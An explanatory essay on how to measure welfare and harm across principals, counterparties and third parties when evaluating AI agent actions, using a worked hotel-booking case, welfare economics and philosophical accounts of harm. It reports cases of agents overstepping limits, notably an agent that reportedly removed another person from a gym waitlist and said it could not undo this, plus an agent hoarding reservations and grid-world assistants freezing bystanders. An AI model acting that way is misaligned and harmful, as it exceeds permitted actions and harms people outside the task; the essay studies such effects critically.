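# Measuring welfare and harm across stakeholders when evaluating AI agent actions

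## The question and a worked case

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting outside the conversation. For example, it can search for a hotel, fill in the booking form and pay the deposit while the user does something else. Developers mostly judge agents by whether they complete the task. Welfare economists, who study whether a change leaves people better or worse off, consider everyone it affects, not only the person who asked for it.

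Applying the wider test to an agent means finding out who its action made better off, who it made worse off and by how much, and then deciding whether the action was good on balance. Most of the tools for this are older than AI agents. Economists developed some to judge taxes and public works, and philosophers and statisticians developed others to define when an event harms a person.

### What task success leaves out

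Agents often compete for things that only one person can have, such as the last table on a Friday night or a place in a full class. When an agent gets one of these for its user, it takes it from someone else. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, describes a case from Australia in which a man asked his agent, which ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent reportedly removed another gym-goer from the list, which moved him from fourth place to third. According to Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent then told him that it could not put the other person back. The only source for the story is the man's own blog post, which he has since deleted, so it may not have happened as told.

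Less dramatic reports support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* describes a test by the news site The Verge, in which Meta's personal agent, Muse, held ten one-of-a-kind items on the resale site The RealReal for hours by renewing 20-minute reservations. The agent bought none of them, and no other shopper could buy them while it held them. Automated bookings can also burden businesses. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants have had trouble managing automated reservation requests. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, asks whether a person booking by hand can still get a table at a sought-after restaurant. This is a question rather than a measurement, but it is the right one to ask about a booking agent that succeeds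 every time.

Researchers who test agents rarely ask this question. In one of the more careful recent tests, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) at the company Wajo evaluated the company's own assistant, Fo. They built a simulated world of restaurants, shops, clinics and airlines, each with its own website, inbox and phone line, and gave Fo and three foundation models errands to run there. Completion is the share of errands that the agent finished without a person stepping in. Trust is the share of runs, on tasks that contain a trap, in which nothing happened that the user had not agreed to, such as a message to someone the user never approved, spending past the user's limit, or a private detail on a shared thread. Fo completed 71% of its errands and kept the user's trust on 94% of the trap runs. The foundation models, which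 had the same tools and only basic instructions, completed 50% to 64% and kept trust on 59% to 75%.

Both scores measure how well the agent served its user. An unwanted email to a stranger counts against the agent because the user did not approve it, whether or not the stranger minded. An agent that took the last table from another diner would pass on both scores, provided its user wanted the table and had agreed to the price. The method could be extended to cover effects on other people. The graders already check every simulated business's records after each run for changes the task did not call for, and the designers of each task declare in advance which outcomes count as violations. The designers could add other customers with something to lose and record what happened to them.

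Finishing the task does not even guarantee that the user gained. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an agent to writing a contract, because nobody can spell out in advance what they would want in every situation. The agent will therefore sometimes buy something its user would not have chosen, and the user bears that mistake. If many agents make the same mistake, for instance because they all favor one marketplace, prices shift for everyone who shops there, including people who have never used an agent. Hadfield and Koh note that this price effect disappears when each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. They also cite a model in which the gap between what people want and what their agents buy pushes prices down, leaving consumers better off even after accounting for the mistakes. An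 evaluator therefore has to look for gains to other people as well as losses.

A lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent's action harmed no one, because the people who lost out often cannot complain. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator can hold a complete technical record of the cancellation while the passenger has received no notice and has no way to get it corrected. They audited 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring traces, the records of what an agent did, were clearly visible in 37 of the documents, but a way to challenge what the agent had done was clearly visible in only one. They picked documents rich in technical detail, and the audit covers only what is public, so companies may have complaint routes that they do not describe.

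### The terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. A *counterparty* deals directly with the agent, as a seller does, and a *third party* is anyone else the action affects. All of them are *stakeholders*, which here means any party whose welfare the action can change. In the gym story, the man is the principal, the gym is the counterparty, and the other people on the waiting list are third parties, including those who moved up a place when the agent removed someone ahead of them.

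*Welfare* is how well a person's life or situation goes for that person, however one measures it. Money, health and a person's own report of how they feel are all measures of welfare, and they can disagree. *Harm* is a loss of welfare caused by an action, relative to a stated *baseline*, the situation with which one compares the outcome. Someone who is badly off has therefore been harmed only if the action made them worse off than at the baseline.

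An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that its parties do not pay for. The textbook example is factory smoke, which neighbours breathe even though they take no part in buying or selling the factory's goods.

A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. If Δ₁, Δ₂, … Δₙ are the changes in n people's welfare, every Δ must be zero or more, and at least one must be above zero. This test is demanding because even one person's small loss is enough to fail it. It is useful because nobody has to decide whose gain matters more.

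A *social welfare function* is a formula that ranks outcomes by combining everyone's welfare. The simplest one adds up each person's welfare and ranks outcomes by the total. Others give more weight to people who are worse off. If a change benefits someone and harms no one (a Pareto improvement), any formula that rises with each person's welfare will rank it as better. If someone loses, two reasonable formulas can rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Choosing between the formulas is a moral decision that data about the agent can't settle.

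### The order of the steps

Judging an agent's action takes seven steps.

1. List the stakeholders, including those who never dealt with the agent.
2. Choose the baseline.
3. Estimate the harm: how many people ended up worse off than they would have been at the baseline, and by how much.
4. Choose a measure of welfare.
5. Test for losers. If there are none and someone gained, the action is a Pareto improvement. If there are some, one can still ask whether the winners could repay them and come out ahead.
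6. Compare the losses and gains of different people, and decide whether a dollar lost by one person matters as much as a dollar gained by another.
7. Add everything up with a social welfare function.

These steps mostly have to be done in order. An evaluator must decide what to compare the outcome with before estimating a loss, and must list the people affected before adding up their losses. Estimating harm and choosing a measure are harder to separate, because saying that someone is worse off requires some idea of what counts as worse. In practice, an evaluator starts with a provisional measure, often money, and reconsiders it once the kinds of loss are clear.

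Reporting only the final total, which is what most people want to see, still requires the earlier choices. Anyone who reports that an agent's action produced a net benefit of so many dollars has already decided who counts and what the baseline is. They have also assumed, usually without mentioning it, that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

### The worked case

The following case is invented, and so are its figures. It is small enough to check by hand.

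Ana asks her agent to find a room for a night when almost everything is full. The agent checks a booking site constantly and books the last free room within moments of it appearing. Chloe was searching the same site by hand and would otherwise have got the room. Ben, who owns the room, would have let it either way, so his gain is only the extra that Ana's booking brings him over Chloe's. The agent's constant checking also slows the site down, and a thousand other users each wait two seconds longer for their pages to load.

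The table shows how each person's position changes compared with Chloe getting the room. The dollar figures represent what the change is worth to that person. The thousand users' time is priced at $18 an hour, or half a cent a second, so a two-second wait costs each of them one cent.

| Party | Role | People | Change for each | Change in total | Yearly income of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Principal | 1 | +$60 | +$60 | $80,000 |
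| Ben | Counterparty | 1 | +$20 | +$20 | $40,000 |
| Chloe | Third party | 1 | −$30 | −$30 | $20,000 |
| Other site users | Third parties | 1,000 | −$0.01 | −$10 | $40,000 |
| All | | 1,003 | | +$40 | |

Ana's agent did its job. She has her room, she agreed to the booking, and Ben is pleased to have her. An evaluation that counted only Ana, the principal, would record a success. One that also counted Ben would record a larger success, since together they are $80 better off.

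Chloe and the site users lose $40 in total. Subtracting that from the $80 gives the first result, a net gain of $40. But 1,001 people lose and only two gain, so the action is not a Pareto improvement.

The sum and the count of losers respond to different things. If the agent had checked the site less often, slowed nobody down and still got the room, the sum would have risen by only $10, to $50, but the number of losers would have dropped from 1,001 to one. That remaining loser, Chloe, bears three quarters of the total loss in the original case, so the count mostly reflects people who would never notice their loss. The sum's weakness is that it doesn't depend on who gains or loses. It would be the same if Ana had lost the $30 and Chloe had gained the $60.

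The only people in a position to rate the agent's work are the two who gained from it. Chloe sees only that the room is gone, as rooms often are, so she would have little reason to complain. She does not know that an agent took it or that the agent was checking the site far more often than she could. Ana does not know that Chloe exists. The site's users notice a slow page at most.

The +$40 does not take incomes into account. The table includes them because Chloe earns a quarter of what Ana does, and many economists hold that a dollar matters more to a poorer person. The baseline, in which Chloe gets the room, is one reasonable choice among several, and Chloe counts as a loser only because of it. The later steps of the judgement will change the verdict on Ana's agent, in some cases from good to bad, without changing the facts about what the agent did.

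## Who is affected: third parties and externalities

The worked case came with a list of stakeholders, but for a real booking the evaluator has to draw up that list, and the people who lost the most may be the hardest to find.

### Drawing up the list

The law of agency, which governs one person acting for another, offers a narrow starting point. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard American restatement of that law, which usually covers three parties: the agent, the principal and the "third parties with whom the agent interacts". A third party in this legal sense is therefore a counterparty as defined earlier, such as Ben. Chloe never interacted with Ana's agent, so a list based on agency law would leave her out.

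A wider search starts at the transaction and works outwards. The table shows what to look for and the results for Ana's booking.

| Party | How to find them | Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who gave the instruction? | Ana |
| Counterparties | Who received a message, order or payment from the agent? | Ben, and the owner of the booking site |
| Rivals for the same good | Who would have had it otherwise? | Chloe |
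| Users of shared systems | Who else depends on the servers, rooms or staff time that the agent used? | The thousand other site users |
| Identifiable groups | Do the losers have something in common? | People who search by hand |
| People affected later | What will be scarcer or harder to get afterwards? | Travellers who meet new barriers if the site's owner reacts to automated traffic |

The worked case left out one party found by the search, the owner of the booking site. The owner deals directly with Ana's agent and is a counterparty, like Ben. The owner's gain is zero in the figures, on the assumption that either guest brings the same commission and that the extra traffic costs almost nothing. The assumption about traffic could be wrong for a small site with an expensive server.

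The categories overlap. Chloe is both a rival for the room and one of the people who search by hand, so her $30 should be counted only once. Grouping people helps show whether losses keep falling on the same kind of person, which a total does not reveal.

People affected later are easy to miss because they may not have lost anything yet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Each booking immediately leaves colleagues with fewer options, but they notice only when they next need a room.

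An action's effects continue indefinitely, so the evaluator has to stop counting them somewhere. It is safer to stop when a whole group's likely loss is too small to change the verdict than when the loss per person is trivial. A per-person cutoff would leave out the thousand site users, who lose a cent each but together bear a quarter of the total loss.

### Animals and AI systems

Suppose Ana asks her agent for the cheapest eggs in town, and it orders from a farm that keeps its hens in cages. If hens have welfare, the cages cause harm that neither Ana nor the farmer bears. The case for counting hens among the affected parties is that they can suffer, and suffering is bad for whoever feels it. Some philosophers reply that only beings who can make and keep agreements have moral claims. Economists have a more practical worry, that their usual measures of welfare rely on what people say or pay,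 and hens do neither. A standard cost-benefit analysis counts the hens' treatment only through people who would pay to improve it. But both objections also apply to infants, who cannot make agreements or pay for anything, and hardly anyone would exclude them.

It is unclear whether AI systems have any welfare to count. If Ana's agent out-negotiates a seller's agent, the seller's agent is worse off only if things can go well or badly for it. One argument for listing AI systems as stakeholders is that nobody knows what produces experience, so nobody can rule it out in software, and a mistake would affect every copy of the system. An argument against is that a model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any, so its statements are weak evidence that it does. Counting each running copy would also let a company outweigh every human stakeholder by starting more copies.

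Desai and Riedl treat AI agents only as software. They worry that applying agency law directly to AI agents helps people who want to argue that software is, or will become, conscious. They cite Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for the opposing view that once artificial general intelligence arrives, the law should treat it as it treats humans. Legal standing would not settle whether an AI agent has welfare, though, since a company can own property and sue without feeling anything.

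The practical approach is to assess effects on animals and AI systems separately and report the verdict with and without them. Including these effects makes little difference in the case of Ana's room but could change the verdict on the eggs. Researchers have begun to test whether models show regard for other AI systems, but such tests cannot show whether those other systems could be harmed.

### Taxing the cost or bargaining over it

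The two-second wait that Ana's booking imposes on the site's other users is an externality. The English economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), proposed taxing an activity by the amount it costs others. Suppose Ana's agent checked the site 500 times to get the room, and the checks cost other users $10 in all. Pigou's tax would then be two cents a check. Ana would still send her agent, since she would pay at most $10 for a gain of $60. But she would now have a reason to make it skip only the checks worth less to her than the two cents they cost others, which probably include many of the 500. The tax does not by itself repay the people who waited, because the money goes to the government.

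*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes a private charge similar to Pigou's tax. Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage traffic, lets site owners bill AI agents for crawling their pages. The resemblance is imperfect because the owner sets the price. An owner has reason to charge for server costs and for customers who leave when pages are slow, but much less reason to charge for the time of customers who wait and stay.

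A tax office must also be able to measure what it taxes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that utilities already record how much electricity and water a data centre uses, but that separating AI use from other computing is much harder. Companies may also move the taxed activity somewhere cheaper. Some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to a tax.

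In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected that this approach treats one side as the sole cause of the harm. Ana's agent slows down the other users, but a rule that stops the agent means Ana loses her room. Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the outcome that is worth most in total, whoever holds the right at the start.

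In the booking example, if the site's users have a right to a fast page, Ana can buy their consent for one cent each, $10 in all, and still come out $50 ahead. If Ana has the right to check as often as she likes, the users would pay at most $10 to stop her, and she would want at least $60. In both cases the agent checks the site and Ana gets the room, and the starting right determines only whether Ana or the users bear the $10 loss.

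However, bargaining takes time. If each user needs ten seconds to read and accept Ana's offer, and their time is worth half a cent a second, each spends five cents' worth of time to settle a one-cent loss. Over a thousand users, the negotiation would use $50 worth of time to solve a $10 problem. Economists call such expenses *transaction costs*, and they are the usual reason for using a tax or a rule instead.

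### The slow site and the lost room

Chloe loses $30, three times what the thousand users lose combined. Yet most economists would tax Ana's agent for slowing the site and not for Chloe's loss.

The two losses differ in whether somebody else gains what was lost. Nobody gains the two seconds that the users lose, and economists call this a *real* externality. A *pecuniary* externality works through prices. If extra demand raises the price of a room by $5, the guest pays $5 more and the owner receives $5 more, so the total does not change. Chloe's loss comes through competition in a similar way, because somebody still sleeps in the room.

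Suppose Ben's extra $20 comes from Ana paying a higher price. Leaving out the slow site, the changes for Ana, Ben and Chloe add up to 60 + 20 − 30 = $50, which is how much more the room is worth to Ana than to Chloe. The $20 cancels out because Ana paid it and Ben received it. In a market where prices adjust freely, the price also acts partly as a tax. Ana has to outbid the next person to get the room, so she already pays at least what it is worth to that person, and taxing her for Chloe's disappointment would charge her twice.

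An evaluator therefore cannot just delete Chloe's row from the table. Without it the sum would be 60 + 20 − 10 = $70, which is $30 too high, because part of what Ana and Ben gained is what Chloe lost. The correct way to leave out competitive effects is to replace Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's figures with the $50.

The economists' argument also assumes that prices allocate the room to whoever values it most. If Ben's price is fixed and the room goes to whoever clicks first, a fast agent can win it for someone who hardly needs it. Had Ana gained only $5 from the room, the three changes would have added up to −$5 even before counting the slow site. The race itself also does real harm, because agents that compete on speed load the servers. More generally, Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that externalities are the rule where information is imperfect and markets are incomplete, as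 Krier recounts in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In such markets, even a pure price change can make the economy less efficient.

Data centres can both transfer money away from nearby residents and cause real losses. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Where the increase comes from more buyers competing for the same power, generators gain what residents lose. But the steel and labour used for new power lines are a real loss, as are the drops in water pressure that some host communities say interrupt their supply. Utilities can also build for demand that never arrives and charge all their customers for it, so a household may pay more without using more. Ohio's regulator has responded by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of the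 capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

An effect through prices or competition can matter ethically even when it doesn't change efficiency, because efficiency ignores that Chloe is much poorer than Ana. Still, not every competitive loss is a wrong. Anyone who takes a job disappoints the other applicants, and most people accept losing a room to someone who got there first. The complaint is stronger when one side can never win. If agents always beat people who search by hand, Chloe's loss is part of a pattern, and an evaluator needs records from many nights to see it.

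### What changes when agents act

Agents impose small losses on strangers more often than people do, and with less effort. If Ana's booking were repeated a thousand times, each of the site's thousand regular users would lose 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. At $18 an hour, that time is worth $10 per person, or $10,000 in total. An evaluation that assessed each booking separately and ignored losses under, say, five cents per person would miss the entire loss.

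The companies that provide agents have little reason to prevent such harm. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model an agent that works inside its user's account on a platform. Automated use can load the platform's systems, make fraud harder to detect and expose other people's data. The agent's provider bears only part of this harm, so it invests too little in preventing it. Zhang and Xu propose a certificate for agents that respect traffic limits, keep auditable records and let the user withdraw permission. A platform could not turn away a certified agent just for being automated, but it could still block uncertified ones. In Ana's booking, a traffic limit would prevent most of the slowdown on the site. It would do little for Chloe, because an agent that keeps within the limit can still be faster than she is.

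Agents also tend to act alike. A thousand agents built on the same model may all refresh a site in the second when cancellations appear, whereas people searching by hand would visit at scattered times. Even without shared timing, agents can crowd a market by making it easier to act. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. If AI can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort, it makes sense for each applicant to send many more. Employers then have to sift through many more applications and find it harder to pick the right person, so the market may work worse for all the applicants even though each acted sensibly.

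When many agents act together, it is hard to tell which of them caused the harm. Suppose forty agents are watching the booking site, and pages slow by two seconds once more than thirty are running. Removing any one agent leaves the site just as slow. If an agent's harm is measured by the effect of removing it alone, each agent has caused none, even though stopping all forty would save a thousand people two seconds per page.

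One way to divide the responsibility is to imagine the forty agents starting up in random order. The first thirty have no noticeable effect. The thirty-first slows the site and causes the whole $10 loss, and the rest make it no worse. Each agent has a one in forty chance of being the thirty-first, so its average share of the loss is 25 cents. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. It gives a sensible answer here, but calculating it requires knowing how many agents were running and how many it took to slow the site. The site's owner may have that information, but Ana and the people waiting do not.

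Better records might help. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an auditable chain that links the data an agent read to its decision, action and effect. They consider it an open question whether such records would be enough to price an agent's effects on outsiders for legal liability. They add that nobody has yet measured how much harm agents in real use do per unreviewed action.

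Records do not help people who never see them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents for effects on third parties and ways to challenge an agent's actions. The sample included research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 documents, partly visible in 15 and unclear in 18. A way to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one, partly visible in 28, unclear in 31 and absent in three.

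Shi and DiFranzo conclude that visible third-party effects rarely came with notice or a route to contest the action, but they do not count how often documents had both visible effects and these safeguards. Only one document had a clear route to contest the action, so at most one of the 30 documents with clear third-party effects can also have had a clear route. That document was a general account of how to design AI that people can contest, and did not describe a working agent. One person did all the coding, so the distinction between "partly visible" and "unclear" is uncertain, but it would take a great many errors to account for the difference between 30 and one.

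They recommend giving each consequential action an identifier that an outsider can quote in a complaint. They also argue that permissions should name the people an agent may affect as well as the accounts it may use, so that access to a shared calendar would not entitle an agent to cancel a colleague's meeting. These measures suit people who appear in the records, such as a passenger whose flight an agent has cancelled. They suit Chloe less well, because she had no booking and no record connects her with the room.

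### Letting agents do the bargaining

If transaction costs are the obstacle to Coase's bargains, cheap software negotiators might make them possible. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, describes a system in which each person has an agent that knows their preferences and deals with other agents continuously. In one of his examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma announces a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within moments and name a single price for accepting a factory's extra emissions.

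Krier answers several objections. To stop a resident from holding out for an absurd sum, neighbours could each enter the least they would accept, and software could combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. People who repeatedly name inflated prices could pay a fee proportional to their claim. Poorer people could receive free or subsidised agents, and some community decisions could be made by equal votes instead of money. Courts would still have to enforce the deals. Krier leaves dangers that bargaining cannot handle, such as the release of a pathogen, to the state.

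Krier concedes that who starts with which right affects the outcome as well as who pays. Someone short of cash may sell a right cheaply because they need the money, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Krier regards the starting rights as a choice for democratic politics. In the booking example, if Chloe had a right to the room, Ana could buy it from her for $40, leaving Chloe $10 better off than if she had kept it, whereas Chloe gets nothing if the room belongs to whoever is fastest.

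Giving Chloe such a right, however, would encourage false claims. Nobody owns an available room before booking it, so if losing rivals could collect payment for standing aside, users could profit by having their agents declare an interest in rooms the users never meant to book. Even when negotiation is easy, people still have an incentive to misstate what something is worth to them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary and self-financing procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

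Krier suggests that a negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing. That would be a large saving in a dispute over a factory, but each user of the slow booking site has lost only one cent, so even pennies per person would be too expensive. Krier expects the cost to keep falling towards zero, which would eventually make negotiation practical here too. Until then, a limit on traffic is simpler.

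Lower transaction costs can also create externalities, as the surge in job applications shows. Some of the effort agents save was useful because it showed that an applicant was serious. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to deliberately reintroduce some friction, for instance by charging for each post.

### Building the cost into the agent's goal

Taxes and bargains work on an agent from outside. Developers can also change what the agent is trying to achieve. An early version of this idea comes from Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Ordinarily the reward covers only the program's own task. They added a term for how well other parties could do afterwards:

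- At every step but the last, reward = α₁ · r₁
- At the last step, reward = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the reward for the task and s′ is the state of the world when the agent finishes. V(s′) is the total reward someone else could expect to collect starting from that state. The agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so the formula averages over several possibilities, weighted by their probabilities P(V). The factor γ discounts later rewards, and α₁ and α₂ are the *caring coefficients*. When α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else, and as α₂ rises, it will give up more of its own reward for their sake.

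Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world where two agents each need a hammer, some wood and the only key to a factory. In one version, both agents act at the same time, and the first receives a share of the second's reward along the way. The first agent's weight on its own reward, α₁, stays at 1. Every step subtracts a point, so all the scores are negative.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
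|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and saves the second agent 90, so it is worth doing once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the first agent's score by eight points and saves the second agent eight, so it is worth doing only when α₂ is above 1. A tiny weight on the second agent's welfare therefore produces nearly all the benefit, while a weight above 1 only moves the burden from the second agent to the first.

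Giving others too much weight can even lower the total. In another example, a gardener loses 20 points whenever someone walks through the flowers. An agent that gives the gardener a weight of 1 takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer path. Building the fence loses more points than it saves by preventing the trampling.

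A weight of 1 makes the agent count other people's losses as its own, as Pigou's tax does with money. If Ana's agent gave everyone else the weight α, the booking would be worth 60 + α(20 − 30 − 10), or 60 − 20α. The agent would give up the room only if α were above 3, meaning it weighted strangers' welfare more than three times as heavily as Ana's. But if it could get the room with fewer checks, almost any positive weight would make it check less often, just as the agent in the grid returns the key.

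The formula's inputs are hard to determine. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how to estimate other people's values realistically, and that different parties' rewards may be on different scales. The formula also applies the penalty only at the end, which can give an agent an incentive never to finish. A developer could also set the coefficient so that the agent tries to harm others. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) restated the method with separate weights for individuals or groups, a step towards the fairness rules used in adding up welfare. They ran no new experiments, but gave the example of a robot cook in a shared student kitchen, which should leave some milk for others and keep allergens away from students with severe allergies.

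Yang and colleagues measure bystanders' *empowerment*, or how much their actions affect what happens next, which doesn't require knowing what they want. If a bystander ends up in the same place whatever they do, their empowerment is zero. The researchers generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help the user. Each assistant tried either to increase the user's empowerment or to guess the user's aim and help achieve it. Depending on the assistant's goal and abilities, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds.

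Both extremes come from the same worlds, in which the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. Assistants that guessed the user's aim reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of these worlds, often by freezing the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in only 27%. The harm therefore depended heavily on the assistant's goal, not only on its abilities. In some other worlds, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did not benefit the user.

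These percentages may look more alarming than they are. They include any drop in empowerment, however small, compared with an assistant that acts at random rather than with no assistant. The worlds are also five-by-five grids, which are very different from a booking site.

In another trial, Yang and colleagues gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's, which is equivalent to a caring coefficient of 1. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The method also requires information about what actions each bystander could take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

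## Worse off than what? Choosing the baseline

Counting a $30 loss for Chloe assumes that she would have got the room if Ana's agent had left it alone, and no booking record can confirm that.

### Comparing with what would have happened

The most widely discussed definition of harm, which philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*, makes the same kind of comparison. Under this account, as stated in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if they would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. That world is the one that differs as little as possible from the real one, apart from the missing event.

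A simpler approach is to compare Chloe's situation before and after the booking. She had no room before and has none now, so by this measure she was not harmed. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, gives the usual objection. Someone who stops a surgeon from curing a blind patient harms the patient, even though the patient's sight is the same as before. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the before-and-after comparison, arguing that such examples don't refute it and that it is more plausible than the counterfactual version.

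Another approach is to count certain conditions, such as pain, disability or death, as harms in themselves, without comparing them to a baseline. This approach has trouble distinguishing between two people with equally dim vision, one injured in a car accident and the other partly cured of blindness by a surgeon, though only the first has been harmed. It also misses losses that leave someone well off, such as the theft of half a lottery jackpot.

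The counterfactual account gets these cases right. It has more difficulty with three others.

### When something else would have done the damage

Suppose a second agent, working for Dan, was half a second behind Ana's. Without Ana's agent, Dan's would have taken the room and Chloe would still have had nothing. On the counterfactual account, Ana's agent harmed Dan but not Chloe. As with the forty agents on the slow site, people who search by hand can lose every room to agents even though no single agent counts as harming them.

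Philosophers call this problem *preemption*, because one cause acts before another can do the same damage. In an example from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which most people find absurd.

Northcott warns against relying too heavily on such reactions, because they vary between cases with the same structure. In one case, a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same, and people agree that the loan shark harmed him. In another, a fielder catches a baseball that was heading towards the moon but would have dropped to the ground a moment later, and nobody thinks the catch protected the astronauts there. In both cases something else would have produced the same result, but people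 credit only the loan shark with an effect. Northcott concludes that preemption does not yet justify rejecting the counterfactual account.

Sometimes the backup cause is the same agent. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. Compared with what would have happened, Batman is better off. Daniel Immerman proposes comparing an action with the agent doing nothing at all, which makes the tear gas harmful again. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) offers a counterexample to this proposal. Immerman's proposal also wouldn't count Chloe as harmed, since Dan's agent would have taken the room if Ana's had done nothing.

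"Doing nothing" is still a tempting baseline for software, because a developer can always let an agent refuse. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models an agent that scores the harm of each of its options, which always include refusal. The agent's choice is therefore never worse than refusing by its own score, but it can be worse on one of the four kinds of harm that make up the score.

In practice, an evaluator can handle preemption by also asking what would have happened without any of the agents. If no agents had been trying to get the room, Chloe would have got it, so together they cost her $30. Dividing that loss among them is a separate problem, like dividing the blame for the slow site.

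### Failing to benefit someone

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favour.

In Northcott's version, a friend promises to water some house plants while their owner is away, but forgets, and the plants die. The Queen of England did not water them either, and they would have lived if she had. Only the friend harmed the owner, because only the friend was supposed to water the plants.

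Expectations can affect whether an act counts as harm, even when the causal facts stay the same. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give the example of tipping in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A diner who leaves no tip seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

This matters for agents because they could always have done more to help. Ana's agent could have found Chloe another hotel, but it had no duty to. But if the site's rules required agents to release unwanted rooms within an hour, an agent that kept one overnight would harm whoever was waiting for the room. The evaluator needs to know what people were entitled to expect, and can't learn that from the agent's logs.

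### People who would not otherwise exist

Some actions affect who is born. Suppose an agent that manages a fertility clinic's schedule moves a couple's appointment to a month when the mother is taking a medicine that gives their child a painful lifelong condition. The child's life is still worth living. If the agent had kept the original date, a different egg and sperm would have met, and the couple would have had a different, healthy child.

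Without the agent's mistake, the child with the condition would not exist, so the child has no better life to compare with. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. One response is to say that causing someone pain harms them whatever the alternative, which returns to the approach that makes no comparison. Another is to accept that the agent did not harm the child but say it acted wrongly because a healthy child could have been born instead. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Justin Klocksiem defends the account against this objection and four others.

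The problem will rarely arise when agents book rooms. Where it does arise, an evaluator can describe the child's condition and say that there is no baseline to compare it with, instead of entering a zero, which readers might take to mean nothing bad happened.

### Bradley's proposal to drop the concept

Bradley concluded from cases of preemption and failing to benefit that the concept of harm is itself the problem. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and argued that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. An evaluator could follow this advice by listing how well off each person would be under each option, without using the word "harm".

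One reply is that the concept of harm works once the comparison is explicit. For Northcott, every claim about harm contains an unspoken "rather than". Sipping hemlock rather than wine harmed Socrates, but sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it did not. Alastair Norcross similarly holds that we can say only that an act leaves someone worse off than a particular alternative would have. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the ordinary claim that an act simply harms someone. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the counterfactual approach but gives a special role to the alternatives relevant in the situation.

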